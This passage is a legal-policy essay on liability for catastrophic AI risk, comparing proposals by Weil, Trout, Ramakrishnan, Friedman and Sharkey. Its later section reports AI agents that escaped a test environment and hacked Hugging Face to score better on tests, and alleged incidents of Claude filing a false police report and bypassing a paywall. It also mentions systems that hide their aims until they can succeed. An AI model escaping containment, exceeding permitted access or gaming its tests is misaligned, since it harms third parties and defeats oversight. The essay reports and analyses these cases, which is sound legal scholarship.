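An insurer, however, has no more reason than its customer to worry about losses that neither could pay. Weil accepts this and reserves punitive damages in near-miss cases for extreme risks. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as guarding models against theft and monitoring AI agents, largely overlap with precautions against catastrophe. If he is right, many ordinary injuries would have a high elasticity in his formula.

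Financial markets could add some coverage, but probably not much at first. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposed catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. It estimated that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of coverage, perhaps growing to several billion dollars. Even that would be a small fraction of the $1 trillion cost of the catastrophe in Weil's clinical trial example.

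### Trout's objections and his alternative

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raised four objections to Weil's plan. One is the plan's novelty, since it would change punitive damages across all of tort law and might violate due process. Weil concedes most of this, so he looks mainly to legislatures.

Trout also doubts that courts will find enough smaller harms that are correlated with the uninsurable risks. Weil admits that his plan works poorly if developers can be confident that no smaller harm would precede a catastrophe. He told Filan that the plan doesn't need many near misses, only a high probability that a dangerous system would cause one before it caused a catastrophe. Filan worried about very capable systems that either behave well or do enormous damage before anyone catches them. Weil replied that a slightly different system would probably have near misses, so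 developers would still have a reason to take care. But he agreed that some kinds of failure might give no warning and would need other policies. This seems to me the most serious gap in the plan, because a system that hides its aims until it can succeed would not injure anyone beforehand who could sue.

Trout's third objection is that courts' estimates will be erratic and will ignore much of the available information. Weil answers that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are not biased overall. The second point is weaker when awards are this large, because the errors don't cancel. A jury that puts the chance of extinction at one in a million would award $80 billion, and one that puts it at one in 100,000 would award $800 billion. A developer pays the full amount of an award that is too low, but it can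 pay one that is too high only until its money runs out.

A fixed rule would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed raising punitive damages according to how many items a case matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil found the formula arbitrary and many of the items hard to answer with a yes or no. He would welcome a simpler formula that tracked the risk well, but told Filan that the technical knowledge needed to create one did not yet exist.

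Finally, Trout thinks punitive damages leave developers unsure what to fix, so a company might do better to invest in lawyers than in safety. He would have the government charge developers in advance and promise to cover catastrophic losses. Developers would pay a fee, based on the estimated risk, for each training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power.

Experts, including the developers, would supply the estimates in regular surveys. Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. A respondent who expects most others to answer honestly does best by doing the same. Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The fees would help fund safety research.

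The main advantage of Trout's plan over Weil's is that developers pay even if no near miss ever occurs. The government couldn't pay for human extinction either, as Trout recognizes, but the fee would still work as a tax on the risk. Weil objects to such taxes because a careful developer and a careless one can train models of the same size. A tax would have to charge them differently before anything had gone wrong, and he doubts that anyone can yet tell them apart reliably. Trout's plan depends on a well-designed survey being able to do so.

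### Ramakrishnan's objection

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that tests its model and finds a problem has created evidence that the model can cause harm and that the company knew about it. Evidence that it knew can expose the company to punitive damages. In other industries, regulators often require companies to test their products and report the results. For advanced AI, society depends heavily on developers to discover poorly understood risks, so he calls relying on liability alone "in certain respects perverse".

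Weil's plan partly addresses this problem, because *N* depends on what the developer reasonably should have known as well as what it did know. A developer that skipped obvious tests could still face a large award. But its lawyers could dispute what those tests would have shown, while a developer that ran them would have produced evidence for the plaintiffs. Outside evaluators might help estimate *N*, but Ramakrishnan points out that they depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to the models. Insurers could help by charging more for untested systems, though their premiums would reflect only the losses they could pay.

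He also objects to strict liability for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model with a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, or release it more profitably with a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the larger profit. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the developer for having made the safer choice. Weil's punitive damages are meant to correct this problem, because *N* would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other. They work only if a near miss comes first and the developer can pay.

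Even then, a very large award could make matters worse. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing ruin may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He is discussing compensation for an enormous harm, but an $80 billion award in a near-miss case could have the same effect on a company whose system had just proved dangerous.

Ramakrishnan would consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harms, but he thinks regulation has to be the main remedy. He wants the law to require developers to study and reduce the risks, and to give independent inspectors the power to check that they do. Weil doesn't oppose all such rules, but he doubts that regulators know enough to write good ones, and he wants any new statute to explicitly preserve tort liability.

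### Making the industry pay together

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposed that if one leading AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others should pay the rest, with riskier companies paying more. Each company would then have a reason to monitor its rivals and share safety tools with them.

A company might become less careful if it knew that others would help pay its damages. Friedman's simplest solution is to make the company spend all its own money first, although he worries that this could destroy a company whose safety work the world needs. Weil now includes shared liability among the tools for extreme risks. It would make larger damages collectable and does not depend on a near miss. But the companies would still pay only after a catastrophe, and their combined wealth would be the new limit on what the threat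 of damages could deter.

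## Whether damages can cover a risk that everyone bears

Sharkey and Weil both want defendants to pay for more than the plaintiff's loss, and both would put some of the money in a fund. Other writers have had reason to connect the two theories but have not done so. Ramakrishnan cites Sharkey on medical devices and Weil on strict liability. A May 2026 commentary on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, *‘Punitive Damages as Societal Damages,’ by Catherine M. Sharkey*, praises her for treating the windfall as a problem of institutional design. Its examples are fraud, corporate bad faith and defective products, where the harm has already happened. The comparison below is an inference from the two proposals and should not be attributed to Sharkey or Weil.

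Sharkey's work on AI concerns more ordinary accidents. Her 2024 article, *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, proposed handling harm from AI under the law of defective products. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can often decide these cases without knowing what happened inside the model. A jury can ask whether the company acted reasonably or whether the product's design was defective. Abraham and Sharkey also reject a single rule for all AI, and would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or a legislative scheme, depending on the setting. Their abstract doesn't mention punitive or societal damages, and the option of a legislative scheme is the closest it comes to Sharkey's earlier treatment of diffuse harms.

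### Malice and the windfall

Weil needs courts to award very large sums against developers who were neither malicious nor reckless. Sharkey's theory could help him, because compensation doesn't depend on malice. If the extra damages in a near-miss case counted as compensation, strict liability would be enough to justify them.

Sharkey also pointed out that courts had been awarding punitive damages in strict products liability cases since *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell*, a 1967 California decision. She thought this was hard to reconcile with any requirement of malice. These awards give Weil only limited support, since plaintiffs in such cases usually still have to prove serious misconduct to win punitive damages. In *Toole*, for example, the drug company had given regulators false test data. Sharkey would also require recklessness before a jury could award societal damages for specific harms.

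Her theory also addresses the windfall, which reaches $800 million per participant in Weil's extinction example. Weil's proposed AI safety fund would work much like one of Sharkey's proxy funds. In one respect it would fit her theory better than the cancer research fund in *Dardinger*, which did not help the insurer's other victims. Extinction risk falls on everyone, so research that lowers it helps the same people the developer endangered. But the research can only lower future risks, so it can't compensate anyone for a danger that has already passed.

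Plaintiffs would have to keep some of the money, or few would pay to prove how close a system came to causing a catastrophe. In 1982 the law professor Dorsey Ellis listed seven purposes of punitive damages, including encouraging private citizens to enforce the law. Sharkey, who cites the list, thought that purpose might be worth exploring for diffuse harms. The plaintiffs' share could be small. In Weil's milder example, where each participant receives $20 million, keeping 1 percent would give each of them $200,000 on top of full compensation.

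Sending the rest to the government raises a constitutional problem. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1989 that this ban does not apply to punitive damages in a private lawsuit when the government has no right to a share. If a state collects a share for its own fund, the ban may apply. Sharkey thought her approach would reduce the problem because societal damages compensate for losses. That argument supports an AI safety fund only if being put at risk counts as a loss.

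### Whether a risk is a loss

Sharkey's solution is narrower than the problem she described. She wrote that juries were setting awards for harms "actually or potentially inflicted" on many people, but her societal damages would compensate only for "real and identifiable societal losses". In the milder clinical trial example, the participants' losses total $10 million and the punitive damages total $2 billion, so more than 99 percent of the payment is for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

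Sharkey's anti-social penalties could cover some of that money, since she thought they might apply to unrealized torts. But classifying Weil's awards as penalties would give up the advantages of calling them compensation, and the Court's limits on punishment would apply in full.

Weil's best precedent under those limits is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). TXO, an oil and gas company, used a worthless deed to cast doubt on Alliance's title to some drilling rights, hoping to renegotiate the royalties it owed Alliance. Alliance spent $19,000 defending its title. A jury added $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times the loss, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award. The lead opinion reasoned that Alliance could have lost millions in royalties if the scheme had worked. It also quoted a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck,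 breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. The West Virginia court said a jury could reasonably make that man pay thousands of dollars.

The gunman example is close to what Weil has in mind, but *Williams* later limited the comparison to harm the plaintiff might have suffered. Extinction would kill the plaintiff too. If a life is valued at $10 million, that potential harm is much larger than the participant's $100,000 injury, but punitive damages of $800 million would still be about 80 times the potential harm. That calculation also ignores how unlikely the catastrophe was, although *BMW v. Gore* described the relevant comparison as one with the harm "likely to result" from the conduct. If a court allowed for the one-in-a-million chance, it would put the plaintiff's expected loss from extinction at $10.

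The theories could also be connected if the law treated exposure to the risk as a loss in itself. Each of the world's 8 billion people would then have a claim worth $10, and the claims would add up to the $80 billion in Weil's example. Nobody would sue for $10, so the developer would escape paying unless a court or legislature combined the claims. Societal damages are meant for cases like this, and the punitive award would become compensation for a tiny loss to each of a very large number of people.

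American law gives this argument little support. In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), a pipefitter had worked around asbestos for about an hour a day for three years. He had no symptoms, but his experts thought the exposure had raised his chance of dying from an asbestos-related disease by at least 1 percentage point. That is 10,000 times the risk in Weil's example. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could not recover for emotional distress unless he developed symptoms. It also denied him a lump sum for extra medical checkups, partly because tens of millions of people might have similar claims.

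In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself to sue for damages. A credit reporting company had labeled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that included terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Court let those 1,853 people seek damages for the reports, but not the other 6,332. The majority compared the second group to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and cannot sue over the danger because she arrived safely.

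Neither decision completely rules out damages for risk. *Metro-North* interpreted a federal statute on injuries to railroad workers, and *TransUnion* limits only the federal courts. Some state courts let healthy people recover the cost of medical monitoring after a toxic exposure. But these plaintiffs have to spend money because of the danger, and the court can measure the expense. The closest equivalent for AI would be the cost of protective measures, such as the extra security an organization needs after someone else's AI agent has attacked its network. Damages under Sharkey's theory could cover those costs for people outside the lawsuit, but the costs would be a small part of what Weil wants developers to pay.

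Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe, which is a good reason to deter developers beforehand. I think this is the strongest part of Weil's case, but it doesn't make the payment a form of compensation.

### Harm outside the state

After *Williams*, Sharkey's single-state reading of *State Farm* holds only for damages that compensate. Even if courts valued each person's exposure at $10, the total for California's roughly 39 million residents would be $390 million, about half a percent of the $80 billion. A federal statute covering the whole country would raise the figure to around $3.4 billion. Either way, the developer would pay for only a small part of the risk it created.

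A state might have a stronger claim to charge a developer for the risk to people outside its borders if the developer trained its system in the state. The Court's territorial objection in *State Farm* was mainly to punishing out-of-state conduct. A California court that charged a San Francisco company for dangerous training there would be regulating conduct within the state, even though most of the people at risk lived elsewhere. Sharkey's article doesn't settle whether compensation could extend that far. She compared the problem to nationwide class actions, where judges also have to consider the limits of a state's authority and whether one jury should decide for the whole country.

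Letting each government charge only for the risk to its own residents would keep a developer's total payments from exceeding the full cost of the risk. If California and France each charged for the whole world's exposure, the developer would pay twice for the same risk. But under this limit, many governments would have to adopt the rule before developers faced anything close to the full cost.

### Legislatures and juries

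An $80 billion award for the public's benefit would look much more like a tax than did the payment to cancer research that troubled Sharkey in *Dardinger*. Her preference for legislatures in cases of diffuse harm therefore applies even more strongly to AI risk. Weil prefers legislatures for the more practical reason that he has doubts about the courts. In his commentary for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, he notes that Congress, as well as the states, could make the changes.

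Sharkey would still ask a legislature for a fixed multiplier, whereas Weil would ask it to have juries estimate the risk of each system. A fixed multiplier would be hard to set for AI. Sharkey's example of five times compensatory damages would bring in $50 million from the clinical trial, far below the $2 billion Weil would charge. A multiplier high enough for that case would be far too high for a chatbot that had given someone bad tax advice.

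The statute would therefore have to say which systems or injuries were dangerous enough to count. Ramakrishnan explains why this is hard in his discussion of strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI. A model that can carry out a long cyberattack on its own is clearly dangerous. A model that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code is harder to classify, as is one that can find them only in simple code. He thinks the sensible way to draw the line is to ask how much risk each model creates and what might justify releasing it, as juries already do in negligence cases.

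He also objects that strict liability leaves out benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A model that helps criminals attack networks may help defenders even more. If releasing it added $2 billion of expected harm but prevented $3 billion, society would be better off. Under Weil's formula, the developer could still owe $2 billion in punitive damages unless the jury subtracted the harm prevented. The objection matters especially for risks that everyone bears, because everyone may share the benefits too. Epstein's point about uncounted gains applies to Sharkey's theory in the same way.

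### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

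Hugging Face could sue for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a computer recover compensatory damages, and punitive damages if there is clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Delangue's statement would not necessarily rule out punitive damages, because California's definition of malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. Under Weil's approach, the question of malice would not arise.

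The lawsuits so far have come from other organizations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reported that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September, saying it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and it isn't seeking damages. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, which OpenAI says is "completely without merit".

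*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes the group's argument that OpenAI unfairly left others to bear the costs of its unsafe decisions. This is the economic argument for making companies pay for the harm they cause, but the group is using it to seek an order to change how OpenAI works. According to the complaint, OpenAI had turned off safeguards against hacking and given the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. If a court accepted those claims, they could also help Hugging Face argue in a damages case that OpenAI had been reckless.

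Four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in November, again seeking only an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. Anthropic's model Claude allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall protecting vote count data in Georgia.

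Under Sharkey's theory, a jury hearing a case brought by Hugging Face could consider only losses that OpenAI had caused, so Philadelphia and Georgia would have to seek compensation from Anthropic. The Australian government might be an absent plaintiff with a valid claim, but its losses were outside the United States. If the University of New Mexico spent money checking its systems because of the attempt, it has a loss that a court can measure. If the attempt failed and nobody had to respond, the university was only at risk.

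Some invented figures show how far apart the two approaches are. Suppose Hugging Face lost $2 million and OpenAI's other victims lost $3 million. If OpenAI had been reckless, Sharkey would have it pay $5 million, including $3 million for the other victims. Suppose a jury also found that OpenAI's testing practices had carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $100 million. If all the injuries were equally good indicators of that danger, Weil's formula would give Hugging Face two-fifths of the $100 million ($40 million) on top of its $2 million.

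The injuries would probably be good indicators, because better containment and monitoring would reduce both ordinary break-ins and the chance of losing control of a more dangerous system. The one-in-10,000 estimate is the difficult part. According to the September complaint, the agents broke in to get data that would help them score better on their tests. That is evidence that they would get around restrictions for a narrow purpose, but much weaker evidence of how likely they were to cause a disaster.

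A court can grant an injunction without putting a price on that danger. An injunction would also protect everyone OpenAI's agents might otherwise harm, including people who could never show a loss. Under *TransUnion*, a sufficiently serious and imminent risk can justify an injunction even when it can't justify damages. Both groups of nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't offer private plaintiffs damages. These cases may establish that developers are responsible for what their agents do, but they won't establish how much a developer should pay for a near miss.

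### Laws that expand and limit liability

California's AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, prevents a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. This makes one part of such cases easier for plaintiffs, and the September complaint relies on the law. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, and the law does not create strict liability or change the rules on punitive damages.

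An Illinois bill would instead limit AI developers' liability for "critical harm". The term covers disasters such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI testified in favor of the bill in spring 2026.

Such a shield would remove claims under Sharkey's theory in the cases with the most victims. It could also protect a developer from paying for a $5 billion disaster that the developer could afford, which would leave the same gap in deterrence as a disaster too large to pay for. By Weil's reasoning, that would be a reason to include the $5 billion disaster when calculating punitive damages for smaller accidents. If courts allowed this, a developer could, strangely, owe money for risking a disaster that it would not have had to pay for if it had happened.
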